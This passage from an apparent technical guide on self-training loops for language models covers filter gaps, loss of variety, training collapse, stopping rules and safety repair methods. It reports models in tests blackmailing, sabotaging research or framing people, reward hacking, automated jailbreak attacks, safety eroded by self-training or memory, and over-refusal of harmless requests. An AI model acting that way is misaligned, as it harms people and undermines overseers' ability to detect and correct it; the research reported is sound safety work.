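Suppose the retrained model's accuracy is within ε of the filtered responses' accuracy. The gain from the round is then within ε of the gap between the filtered responses' accuracy and the model's accuracy before the round. When that gap reaches zero, any remaining improvement comes from side effects of training, such as learning the expected answer format.

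The gap depends on the model as well as the filter. For one prompt that the model answers correctly with probability a, the share of attempts that pass is P = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)β, and

gap = a(1 − a)(1 − β − f) / P.

The factor 1 − β − f is Youden's index, which Rad and colleagues used to predict whether training with a faulty filter would succeed. The factor a(1 − a) is small when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With β = 0.4 and f = 0.1, for example:

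| Accuracy before filtering | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after filtering | 2% | 20% | 69% | 95% | 99.6% |
| Gap, in points | 1 | 10 | 19 | 5 | 0.6 |

The gap therefore closes as the model's answers become consistent, even if the filter is as good as ever. On prompts where the filter prefers a wrong answer, the model becomes consistently wrong, and the gap closes there too.

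With a perfect filter, a model that copied the accepted solutions exactly would reach 100% accuracy on every training prompt it had solved, and would have nothing more to learn after one round. Further rounds help because real training copies imperfectly, and because the new model sometimes solves a prompt for the first time. As accuracy rises, each round yields fewer repaired failures to train on, and the remaining failures are the hardest to repair.

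### Two or three rounds without new information

Song and colleagues tested repeated self-improvement with Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved GSM8K problems, reasoned about whether its own solutions were correct, and trained on those it accepted. The gap in accuracy between the accepted solutions and all the solutions fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged its solutions with a single word instead of written reasoning, the gap disappeared after one round.

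The two smallest models gained more accuracy in the first round than the gap could account for. Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to formatting, because the models often had the right answer but had not written it in the required form. A large first-round gain is therefore a poor predictor of how much later rounds will add.

On some tasks, filtering barely helped to begin with. It improved the accuracy of Qwen2 models on trivia questions by less than one point, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model solved 8.8% of small Sudoku puzzles before filtering, which added 17.0 points. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing on these puzzles, although checking a finished Sudoku is much easier than solving one.

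More recent results do not clearly change the limit of two or three rounds. In the *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* experiments, where the model judged its own responses, the fourth round added only 0.6 points. Costello and colleagues ran four rounds with an answer key, and HS-STaR ran three rounds with 7,500 new problems in each. Both used outside information, so they test a different case.

Song and colleagues tested models from 2024, and a current model might gain more in total. With a suitable method of judging, the gap as a share of the remaining errors grew with pretraining compute. But the 72-billion-parameter model stopped improving about as quickly as the 7-billion-parameter one, so size alone may not make more rounds useful.

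Adding new problems is one way to keep the loop going, since the answer key for a fixed set can only be used to check solutions to that set. Wang, Yuan and colleagues found that adding problems improved their model's specifications more than further pretraining on a library of Lean mathematics did.

### Higher accuracy with less variety

Pass@1 can rise while other abilities decline, which Wu, Li and Liu (2025) call *self-improvement reversal* in *Progress or Regress?*. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the supplied training data, then repeatedly trained each one on its own attempts, filtered with an answer key. They compared SFT on successes, DPO on pairs of successes and failures, and alternating between the two.

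All three methods raised pass@1 on mathematics, programming and everyday knowledge. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's best round beat the starting model by 7.1 points with SFT, 9.2 with DPO and 11.0 with the alternating version. The gains levelled off or slightly reversed after four or five iterations, counting the initial fine-tuning as the first.

Wu, Li and Liu tested whether the later models had learned to solve harder problems. They collected the test problems that a later model solved and the first fine-tuned model did not, then gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. This is weak evidence for multiple-choice questions, because 64 guesses will almost certainly include the right option. The same pattern in mathematics and programming is better evidence that training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable, and it agrees with the flat pass@20 in Costello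 and colleagues' results.

Meanwhile, the solutions became more alike. Wu, Li and Liu drew 50 solutions per problem from Mistral-7B and compared their wording, meaning and, for GSM8K, the equations they used. Variety fell on every measure with all three methods, among both correct and incorrect solutions.

They also trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on this unfamiliar set fell with SFT and with the alternating method. It rose with DPO, but the difference between easy and hard problems widened. The measure they used was

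(accuracy on Level 1 − accuracy on Level 5) / accuracy on Level 1.

Wu, Li and Liu conclude that DPO improved accuracy on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but their measure alone can't establish this because it can rise even when the model improves on both. If accuracy rose from 60% to 72% on Level 1 and from 15% to 16% on Level 5, the measure, here the gap between the two accuracies divided by the higher one, would rise from 0.75 to 0.78. A team can check whether the model got worse at hard problems by looking directly at accuracy on the hardest level.

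Evidence from other loops is mixed on how much is lost. After training with ReST-EM, the largest PaLM 2 model had a higher pass@k than the original at every k that Singh and colleagues tested. It also showed no major decline on 23 difficult reasoning tasks unrelated to the training. Restarting from the original model each round may have helped. In a programming comparison, this gave similar accuracy on APPS to continuing from the previous round's model, but much better results on HumanEval.

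Whether gains reverse also depends on the filter. When Song and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model judged its own answers, pass@k (the share of problems with at least one correct solution in k attempts) fell over the rounds for large k, because the model converged on wrong answers that it judged correct. The decline persisted with a 72-billion-parameter judge but disappeared when the answer key was the filter. Pass@k can hold steady even as variety falls, because it doesn't measure how similar the solutions are.

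### Monitoring exploration

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, try to keep variety from falling by adjusting the sampling in every round. They monitor two abilities. *Exploration* is the model's ability to produce correct and varied solutions, and *exploitation* is how well the reward picks out the correct ones. Their main measurements are:

- **Pass@K-S**, the share of problems with at least S different correct solutions among K attempts. With S = 1 this is ordinary pass@k. A higher S is less sensitive to a single lucky success.
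- **Distinct equations**, the share of different equations among the correct solutions.
- **Reward@K-S**, the share of problems on which the S highest-scoring solutions out of K are all correct.

A single number, the *balance score*, guides the adjustment. Suppose the filter selects n solutions to a problem, of which c are correct and different from one another, and the team wants n* correct solutions per problem. The score is

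min(c/n*, 1) × c/n.

The first factor penalizes having too few correct solutions, and the second penalizes wrong or duplicate ones. With n* = 8, selecting two solutions, both correct, scores 0.25, as does selecting 64 of which 16 are correct. Selecting 10 of which 8 are correct scores 0.8.

At the start of each round, the method tries several values of two settings on 600 training problems and chooses those with the highest average balance score. The settings are the *temperature*, which makes sampling more random as it increases, and the minimum score a solution needs from a reward model that grades reasoning steps. In the mathematics experiment, the temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 in the fifth and mostly stayed there. The model needed a low temperature to find correct solutions while it was weak, then a higher one to avoid repeating itself as it improved. The minimum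 score changed only once, after the first round.

Zeng and colleagues ran nine rounds of 500 training steps each with Mistral-7B. The table gives their results on MATH.

| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the supplied solutions | 17.0% | 60.8% |
| Self-training, answer key only | 23.0% | 57.2% |
| Self-training, answer key and reward model | 23.2% | 62.6% |
| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% |

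With only the answer key, self-training improved pass@1 but left pass@32 lower than ordinary SFT did. An answer key therefore does not always preserve exploration, although it did in Song and colleagues' shorter experiment.

Adjusting the temperature alone gave a pass@1 of 25.0%, and adjusting the minimum score alone gave 24.6%, so the full gain required both. B-STaR also beat the best fixed settings Zeng and colleagues found in a search. Its advantage was smaller with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 29.2% on MATH with B-STaR and 28.2% with ReST-EM. B-STaR's measurements may be more widely useful than its adjustment rule, because they can show a loss of variety while pass@1 is still rising.

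### Collapse with a correct reward

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports a much sharper decline than the gradual ones described so far. Lin trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. A program ran each solution and assigned a reward of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. In one diagnostic run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

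A faulty filter can't explain this collapse, because the same grader determined both the reward and pass@1, so the model earned less reward as it got worse. In Shafayat and colleagues' majority-voting experiment, by contrast, the reward rose as accuracy collapsed. Lin infers from the accuracy curve that continued training narrowed the model around fragile patterns and overwrote its general programming ability, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

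The choice of which saved model to restart from can matter a lot. After 20 further steps, a model restarted from step 50 ended at 81%, one from step 100 at 77%, and one from step 150 at 0%. Penalizing the model for moving away from a reference model did not prevent collapse. In three linked runs of 50 steps, models with a fixed penalty reached at least 94% each time but ended at 7%, 10% and 8%.

The 200-step run used a single random seed. For the main experiments, Lin linked ten 20-step runs, called *campaigns*, each starting from an earlier model. The pattern recurred across several seeds in a milder form. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 fell by an average of 17.6 points from its peak in a campaign to the last step. It fell by more than 20 points in 36% of the campaigns and never by more than 50.

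Part of that average drop is probably noise. Lin took these figures from the pass rate at each training step, which can vary with the problems and samples in that step. The highest of 20 noisy readings will usually exceed the last one, even if the model hasn't changed. Lin also found that about 78% of the typical drop happened in a single step, and noise could account for some of that suddenness too.

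### Early stopping, memory and GRPO

Lin compared three ways to limit the damage:

- **Early stopping** limits the next campaign to three steps more than the current one took to reach its peak, within a range of 8 to 20 steps. It also starts the next campaign from the model saved at that peak.
- **Between-campaign memory**, a method called CARE, records how each campaign went. It then reuses the training settings, runs a shorter trial or rejects the result, depending on how far pass@1 fell from its peak.
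- **GRPO** replaces REINFORCE as the training algorithm.

The table gives pass@1 at the end of ten campaigns for the 7-billion-parameter model, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Algorithm | Additional control | Final pass@1 | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | 11.8% [5.2, 18.3] | 5 |
| REINFORCE | Memory | 13.8% [2.8, 27.3] | 5 |
| REINFORCE | Early stopping | 22.2% [14.1, 28.0] | 3 |
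| GRPO | None | 20.7% [15.7, 25.1] | 5 |
| GRPO | Memory | 20.4% [10.9, 28.6] | 5 |
| GRPO | Early stopping | 17.0% [0.0, 28.1] | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each gave a higher average than plain REINFORCE, but all the intervals overlap. GRPO's advantage came from losing less accuracy from one campaign to the next. It did not prevent the drop within a campaign, which averaged 16.5 points. Combining GRPO with early stopping improved two of the three seeds by 2.7 and 3.7 points. The third seed was above 30% after nine campaigns but fell to zero in the tenth.

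Memory had a clearer effect on the 3-billion-parameter model, where final pass@1 was 9.5% with memory and 4.9% without. The confidence interval for the difference between matched seeds was 0.4 to 8.9 points. Early stopping reached 8.2%, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer memory to this simpler method. GRPO alone reached 6.8%.

The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% on held-out problems. If that figure is comparable with those in the table, none of the six methods improved on the starting model after ten campaigns, and it would have been best to stop much earlier.

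The size of the decline depends heavily on the test, however. After five campaigns with no additional control, the larger model averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out problems and 41.5% on another. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored about the same on both sets, at 37.7% and 34.2%. This disagreement makes the ranking of the methods uncertain and is a strong reason to test every candidate on more than one set.

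Applying these results to rounds of SFT is an inference. The two kinds of update start in the same direction, but reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples and moving the model, whereas SFT on a fixed set soon changes the model little. The reversals found in round-based training by Singh and colleagues, and by Wu, Li and Liu, were also far smaller than a fall to zero. Still, Lin's experiments show that a model can collapse even when the reward is correct, so a team with a reliable answer key still needs a reason to run each further round.

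### A stopping rule

Two to four rounds is a reasonable initial budget. Within it, measured gains should decide whether to continue:

1. Before the first round, set aside two groups of problems that never enter training. One resembles the training problems and serves to compare models. The other contains harder or unfamiliar problems.
2. Save several models during each round, because the best one may come before the end of training. Choose among them by pass@1 on the first group.
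3. For the chosen model, also measure pass@k at a large k, the number of different correct solutions, and accuracy on the second group.
4. Continue if pass@1 has risen by more than chance would explain and none of the other measures has clearly fallen.
5. Otherwise, return to the best earlier model. Run another round only after changing something that could have limited the last one, such as the problems, the filter or the sampling temperature. Stop if that round fails as well.
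6. Keep the best model rather than the latest, and test it once on problems that played no part in the choice. The highest of several scores is partly luck.

A team can judge whether a gain could be due to chance by comparing the old and new models problem by problem. Suppose each model attempts 1,000 problems once. The new model solves 60 that the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one solved. The gain is 2 points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40)/1,000, or 1 point. This gain just meets the common threshold of two standard errors. That standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, which the team can estimate by repeating one round with a different random seed.

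This rule would probably have ended Gemma2-2B's training after the third round, unless the team had a change to try. That round added 0.9 points on 500 problems, or four to five more correct answers, which is hard to tell from chance. The team would have kept the second round's model and skipped the fourth round, giving up 1.6 points of measured accuracy.

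## Repairing unsafe behaviour

The stopping rule in the previous section compares models by accuracy, which requires an answer key. Most unsafe behaviour has no answer key, because deciding whether a model should have refused a request or given different advice takes judgement. The filter is therefore usually another model that reads the response and applies written rules.

A safety filter has to catch both responses that help with something harmful and refusals of harmless requests. If it checks only for harmful help, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, much as the model that always answered "1" did under majority voting. Safety loops therefore also include harmless requests, often ones that look suspicious, and reject responses that refuse them.

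Even with a good filter, a repair may generalize less than it seems to. Suppose a team finds 100 conversations in which a model helped with something harmful, corrects the responses and retrains. The new model refuses all 100 requests. It may have learned why such help is wrong, or only to recognize those 100 conversations and close variants of them, and the team can't find out which by repeating the same test.

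### Safe actions and the reasons behind them

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several repairs on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. In the tests, the model acts as an autonomous agent in a fictional organization and can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The original model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios. Each experiment was one round of training followed by testing, so the results show how far a repair carries over to new situations, but not what happens over several rounds.

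The first repair was close to ordinary filtered retraining. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts of dilemmas much like those in the test, used a judge model to keep those in which the assistant declined the unethical option, and trained on them with SFT. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Filtering with the model that scored responses in Anthropic's regular preference training worked even less well.

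They then sampled responses using a system prompt that instructed the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty and work within established rules. They deleted this prompt before training. The new responses discussed why the unethical option was wrong, whereas many of the earlier ones had simply carried on with the assigned task. With the best prompt, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The results were similar when all the data sets contained exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

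Deleting a prompt before training had the opposite effect in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, where honest programs made a model cheat more. The same mechanism could explain both results. In each case, the model learned the kind of reasoning that the deleted prompt had encouraged, which was about passing tests in one experiment and about ethics in the other. A filter that checks only the final action would accept the transcripts from both of Kutasov and colleagues' data sets, although one set was far more useful than the other. (The reasoning here is the explanation in the visible response, since they trained with the model's separate thinking mode turned off.)

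### Training on advice instead of test cases

Increasing the test-like data from about 30 million to about 85 million tokens reduced misbehaviour further, to about 1%. But 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice achieved the same improvement. These examples look very little like the test, because the assistant has no tools and no goal of its own to protect.

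Most of the benefit depended on rewriting the advice before training. After the model drafted a response, Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time, so conversations about ethics were not enough by themselves. Because Claude Sonnet 4 was also the model that Kutasov and colleagues were repairing, the gain required human-written principles but not a stronger teacher.

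They also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of both models trained on test-like dilemmas. On the test itself, the advice model and the model trained on the larger set of dilemmas had scored about equally well, so the test no longer showed which repair was better.

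Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn that training on cases like the test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations, whether or not they resemble the test, so its test score is a fair estimate of its behaviour elsewhere. One repair lowers the rate to 1% in test-like situations and 18% elsewhere. Another lowers it to 1% in test-like situations and 4% elsewhere. Both repaired models score 1% on the test, so the score no longer shows how often they misbehave elsewhere. A loop that trains on each round's test failures creates this problem because its training set looks more like the test every round.

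Anthropic's released models give some support to the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic dilemmas of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

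The success of the advice data may also be unusual. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment rather than the result of one experiment, but it suggests that a team should assume a repair is narrow until tests of a different kind show otherwise. Lindsey also expects that reading a model's output and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Any filter that judges text would become less reliable for the same reason.

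Finding a repair that works on a known benchmark has become much easier. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked without human direction to train models to correct ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy, one at a time. It improved results on the target benchmarks for all ten without reducing the models' capabilities. An automated search selects whatever raises the target benchmark's score, so evidence from outside that benchmark becomes more important.

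### Learning to recover from flawed reasoning

The advice data taught the model to reason well from the start. *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to recover after its reasoning has gone wrong. It adapts the STaR loop to safety, and each round works as follows.

1. The original model answers a request without any safety rules. A randomly chosen part of its reasoning, which often leads towards a harmful answer, becomes the flawed beginning of a new attempt. Some attempts have no flawed beginning.
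2. The current model receives the request, a set of rules and the flawed beginning, and continues from there. The rules cover safety, but they also ask for helpful and informative answers.
3. If the model fails to refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful and that the earlier reasoning may contain errors.
4. A safety classifier keeps refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.
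5. The developers remove the rules and hints and fine-tune the original model on the accepted responses. The resulting model writes the next round's data.

As in Chen, Gao and colleagues' recovery method for mathematics, the flawed beginning stays in the training example as context but does not count towards the loss. Let x be the request, u the flawed beginning, z the reasoning that follows and y the answer. The loss is

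−log π(z, y | x, u).

This loss makes recovery more likely but doesn't directly make bad starts rarer. Suppose a model starts badly on 80% of harmful requests and recovers in 10% of those cases. If every bad start without a recovery leads to a harmful answer, and no good start does, 72% of its answers to these requests are harmful. Raising the recovery rate to 95% cuts this to 4%, even if bad starts stay as common. The examples with no flawed beginning can also teach the model to start well.

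Wu, Zhao and colleagues ran three rounds on two 14-billion-parameter models. Each round used 5,000 safety requests and 1,000 general ones, and later rounds also reused the general examples from the first. The table gives their main results, from the second round. "Safe" is the average share of safe responses on six sets of attacks, and "refused" is the average share of harmless requests refused on two other sets.

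| | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B: safe | Refused | Qwen3-14B: safe | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.9% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 84.4% | 12.9% | 83.8% | 14.8% |
| SFT on responses written with the rules | 81.1% | 11.6% | 87.4% | 14.0% |
| STAR-S | 93.6% | 11.6% | 95.8% | 14.1% |

Most of the improvement came from rules that people had supplied. Putting them in the prompt raised the share of safe responses by more than 60 points without any training. STAR-S added another 9 to 12 points and made the rules unnecessary at test time. Qwen3-14B refused more than twice as many harmless requests as before, but it also did so after ordinary SFT, so the additional refusals probably came from the rules and not from practising recovery. Leaving out the helpfulness rules raised wrong refusals further, to 18.7%, with almost no change in safety.

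Safety scores rose in each of the three rounds. They were lower when Wu, Zhao and colleagues removed the hints, or both the hints and the flawed beginnings. The round-by-round results don't include wrong refusals, so it's unclear whether the model was also becoming more cautious with harmless requests.

Some evidence suggests that the repair extended beyond its training cases. The training used only single requests and responses, yet Qwen3-14B's score on a safety benchmark for tool-using agents rose from 41.6% to 71.0%. The evaluation is also more convincing because different models judged the training data and the final responses, so a blind spot in the training filter could still show up in the results unless the final judge shared it.

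### One round of ReSI

STAR-S uses the same requests and method in every round. *ReSI* (recursive safety improvement; Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for new failures in each model and chooses a training method to suit them. It automates the whole process, using GPT-4o to propose and revise the training plans, called *recipes*. A recipe specifies the failures to use, the training method, the mixture of data and settings such as the learning rate.

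1. **Find failures.** Three automated attack methods test the current model with requests from a fixed training pool. GPT-4o also acts as the judge and scores each response from 1 to 5. The system keeps the responses that score 5, the most harmful.
2. **Compare recipes cheaply.** The system takes 512 failures from each attack method and tries them with each training method in a short run. One method trains on good responses to harmful requests and to harmless ones that resemble them. Another teaches the model to criticize a response and decide whether it is safe. The third uses reinforcement learning to reward safe answers that don't refuse harmless requests.
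3. **Train at full scale.** Up to two recipes go forward, with all the failures available from their attack methods. If a new model refuses too many harmless requests, the system adds harmless examples that resemble the attacks. If it follows instructions less well, the system adds general tasks or reduces the amount of training.
4. **Promote one model or stop.** The system promotes the model with the largest safety gain among those that meet all the conditions below. If none does, it keeps the current model and ends the loop.

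To qualify for promotion, a new model must satisfy three conditions:

- Attacks succeed less often than they did against the current model.
- The share of harmless requests it answers in full is at most 3 points below the *original* model's.
- Its score for following instructions is at most 3 points below the *original* model's.

The choice of reference model matters in the last two conditions. If each new model could lose 3 points relative to the previous one, the total loss could reach 9 points after three rounds without breaking the rule. *Safin-1.5* (Safin Team, 2026), which uses ReSI to train a model of the same name, gives this as the reason for comparing each new model with the original.

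Small increases in attack success can still add up in Zheng and colleagues' version. When fewer than 5% of attacks succeed on the standard validation set, the system measures the safety gain on a harder set and lets the success rate on the standard set rise by up to 2 points above the *current* model's. Several such rises could pass before the rate reached 5% and the standard set became the main measure again.

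Some accepted recipes also included general tasks or safety examples from earlier rounds. For a DeepSeek model, each round used 8,400 examples, of which 1,680 were general tasks, and the third round also included 1,680 earlier safety examples. For a Ministral model, 484 of the 1,088 examples in the second round came from earlier safety training. The accepted recipes for a Qwen model used neither. Because the recipes differed in many other ways, these results don't show how much the older or general data helped.

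One round for the Qwen model illustrates the promotion rule. The original model had followed the instructions in 98% of 50 test prompts, so a new model needed at least 95% to be promoted. The table shows the candidates the system considered after choosing a source of failures.

| Candidate | Successful attacks, harder set | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Short SFT run, 1,022 examples | 16% | 90% |
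| Full SFT run, 4,092 examples | 26% | 92% |
| Full SFT run, then 20 steps of reinforcement learning | 4% | 96% |

The full SFT run failed the instruction test, so the system did not promote that model. It continued training from the model's weights with reinforcement learning, and the resulting model passed. The attack success rate was 4% after 20 steps of reinforcement learning and 8% after 50, so the extra steps did not help.

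With so few test prompts, luck could easily affect these decisions. Each prompt is worth 2 points, so the rejected and promoted models differed by only two prompts on instruction following. The harder attack set also contained 50 requests, so the difference between 20 and 50 steps came from two responses. A system that tests many candidates on such small samples will sometimes promote one whose weaknesses did not show up in the samples.

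This may have happened in the Safin Team's run. On the final tests, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 95.2% to 86.8%, and instruction following from 92.6% to 87.1%. Both losses exceed the 3 points that Zheng and colleagues allow. Either the run had looser limits, or the damage did not show up in the validation samples.

### Results against an unfamiliar attack

Zheng and colleagues tested the final models with X-Teaming, an attack method they had not used in training or in choosing between models, so its results are the best evidence on whether the repairs generalized. The table shows how often its attacks succeeded and the share of harmless requests that each model answered.

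| Model | Accepted rounds | Attacks succeeded: before | After | Harmless requests answered: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.5% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 100.0% | 27.7% | 96.0% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 98.7% | 37.7% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8% | 43.4% | 88.4% | 85.6% |

On average, the success rate fell from 86.0% to 31.5%, so the repairs extended beyond the attacks that had revealed the failures, but many attacks still succeeded. On new requests from the same source as the training pool, attacks succeeded at most 2.6% of the time after training. A team that tested only on such requests would greatly overestimate how safe the models had become.

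The figures for harmless requests are less independent, because the system used some of those requests to select models. The promotion rule also did not cover some abilities. Ministral's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 71.2% to 66.2%, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 73.4% to 70.1%.

The same judge selected the failures, measured progress and scored the final attacks. Rajput and colleagues' cascade showed the danger of this arrangement, since the errors a filter misses are also missing from its measurements. The scoring rule adds another problem, because an attack counts as successful only if the response scores 5. Under the judge's instructions, a response with explicitly prohibited content can still score 4 if it doesn't directly fulfil the request. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from answers that became less complete without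 becoming safe. The reinforcement learning stage guarded against this by rewarding only scores of 3 or below on harmful requests, but two of the four models didn't go through it.

It is also unclear how much the repeated rounds contributed. Zheng and colleagues report X-Teaming results for the original and final models but not after each round, so the first round may have produced most of the gain. On the Qwen model, an adversarial training method called MAGIC reached the same 17.0% attack success rate as ReSI, although the resulting model answered only 92.0% of harmless requests. MAGIC did much worse than ReSI on the Ministral and DeepSeek models. These comparisons are stronger evidence for choosing a recipe for each model than for running more rounds.

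### How later training can undo a repair

ReSI protects other abilities while it trains for safety, but many loops train for skill without checking safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested how this affects models that generate their own training tasks.

Four of the models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion parameters, trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. A fifth, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had trained on planning tasks in automatically generated environments. All five became less safe. To track the decline, Shao and colleagues repeated the Absolute-Zero training on two of the smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Safety declined gradually, with no single step that a team could identify as the cause.

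Some of the decline may reflect growing competence. Two of the Absolute-Zero models started from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. A base model may fail to give harmful help simply because it answers badly. This explanation is less plausible for the Llama model, which started from a version that already followed instructions.

A sixth model, SEAgent, has 7 billion parameters and operates a computer. It is closest to the loop described here because its training concentrates on the steps that caused its recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites in the examples Shao and colleagues describe. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites. It became less safe in most of the risk categories they tested.

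Shao and colleagues found that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter that removed unsafe examples would not have prevented the decline. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado similarly found that training on harmless tasks can make a model answer harmful requests more often.

Safety training after self-training repaired only part of the damage. A short stage of it raised the share of safe responses from one of the 7-billion-parameter Absolute-Zero models from 59.5% to 62.75%, or 13 more safe responses to HarmBench's 400 requests. The share was still below its level before self-training. Heavier safety training might have done better, but the experiment gives no reason to assume that a team can ignore safety for several rounds and restore it with little effort at the end.

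The largest drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues report came from accumulated memory, not retraining. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from refusing 99.4% of harmful requests to refusing 54.4%, with no change to its weights, after it summarized strategies from earlier tasks and read those summaries in its prompt.

Ordinary training can also reverse a repair that seemed to remove dangerous knowledge. The Safin Team applied a standard *unlearning* method, which changes a model's weights to stop it from giving correct answers on a chosen subject. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 56.9%. Further training on 250 million tokens of standard data raised it to 81.7%. Most of the knowledge had evidently remained in the model, where further training could easily recover it.

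Their alternative was to move the knowledge into additional parts of the network and delete those parts before release. Combined with the same unlearning method, this lowered accuracy to 36.2%. When they restored the deleted parts for later training and then removed them again, accuracy rose only to 40.8%, compared with 64.0% when they trained the reduced model directly. The repair lasted better when new training could store hazardous material in parts that the developers would later remove. It also slightly lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test, from 82.3% to 80.2%.

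Some repairs do survive further training. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues first trained a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, and the improvement in its behaviour persisted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it was a much easier test than several rounds of training for skill. They also say they don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking when the training tasks encourage it.

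A team running a loop that trains for skill can reverse ReSI's promotion rule, so that a more accurate model qualifies only if its responses to harmful requests, and to harmless ones that look suspicious, stay within a set distance of the original model's. Comparing each model only with the previous round's could miss a decline as gradual as the one on HarmBench.

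## Testing each new model before the next round

The model that comes out of one round writes the training data for the next, so the time to catch a fault is between the two. Accuracy on the targeted task can't reveal every fault. A fuller test has five parts:

1. Before retraining, check a random sample of the accepted examples by a method independent of the filter.
2. After retraining, test the new model on held-out tasks of the kind the loop trains on.
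3. Test tasks and behaviours that the loop never targets.
4. Measure the variety of the model's correct solutions.
5. Compare every result with both the previous model and the original one.

The audit comes first because it can stop a bad training set before the team pays to train on it.

### Auditing the accepted examples

The auditor can be a person, a stronger model with a reference solution, or a stricter set of tests. It can't be the filter, because the filter has already accepted every example in the sample. In Rajput and colleagues' cascade, the filter showed a low error rate when the true rate was several times higher.

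Suppose the auditor checks 300 accepted examples and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the upper 95% bound on the share of accepted examples that are wrong is about 1%. If the auditor finds three errors, the bound rises to about 2.6%.

These bounds describe the training set as a whole. In the small example from the first section, 150 of the 750 accepted solutions were repaired failures, so a random sample of 300 would include about 60 of them. Even if none of those 60 contained an error, the error rate among repaired failures could still be nearly 5%. Passes on hard problems are the least trustworthy, so repaired failures should be audited separately. The sample should also cover as many different problems as possible, because solutions to the same problem tend to share mistakes.

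Detecting a change between rounds takes far more examples. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed from each model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Reliably detecting a rise from 3% to 5% takes about 1,500 examples per model. With 300 from each, the team would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting a jump from 3% to 10% takes about 190. A small audit every round therefore guards against sudden failures, but slow growth may become visible only when the team pools audits from several rounds.

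An audit of the accepted examples reveals incorrect solutions, the most direct source of compounding errors. It doesn't reveal correct solutions that the filter rejected, or traits that the next model picks up from correct solutions. It can also miss rare mistakes. If 0.2% of the examples use a shortcut, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of including none of them.

A team can measure false rejects as well as false accepts by running the filter on attempts already known to be correct or incorrect. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested existing benchmark checkers this way in *Veritas*. For 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, they took the correct sequence of actions and removed one step or slightly changed one value. On 33 tasks the official checker accepted at least one of these faulty sequences, and on average it caught only 53% of them.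 On 23 other tasks, it gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. It never rejected a correct variant. Planted mistakes only test for errors that someone thought of, so they can supplement a random audit but not replace it.

### Held-out tasks of the targeted kind

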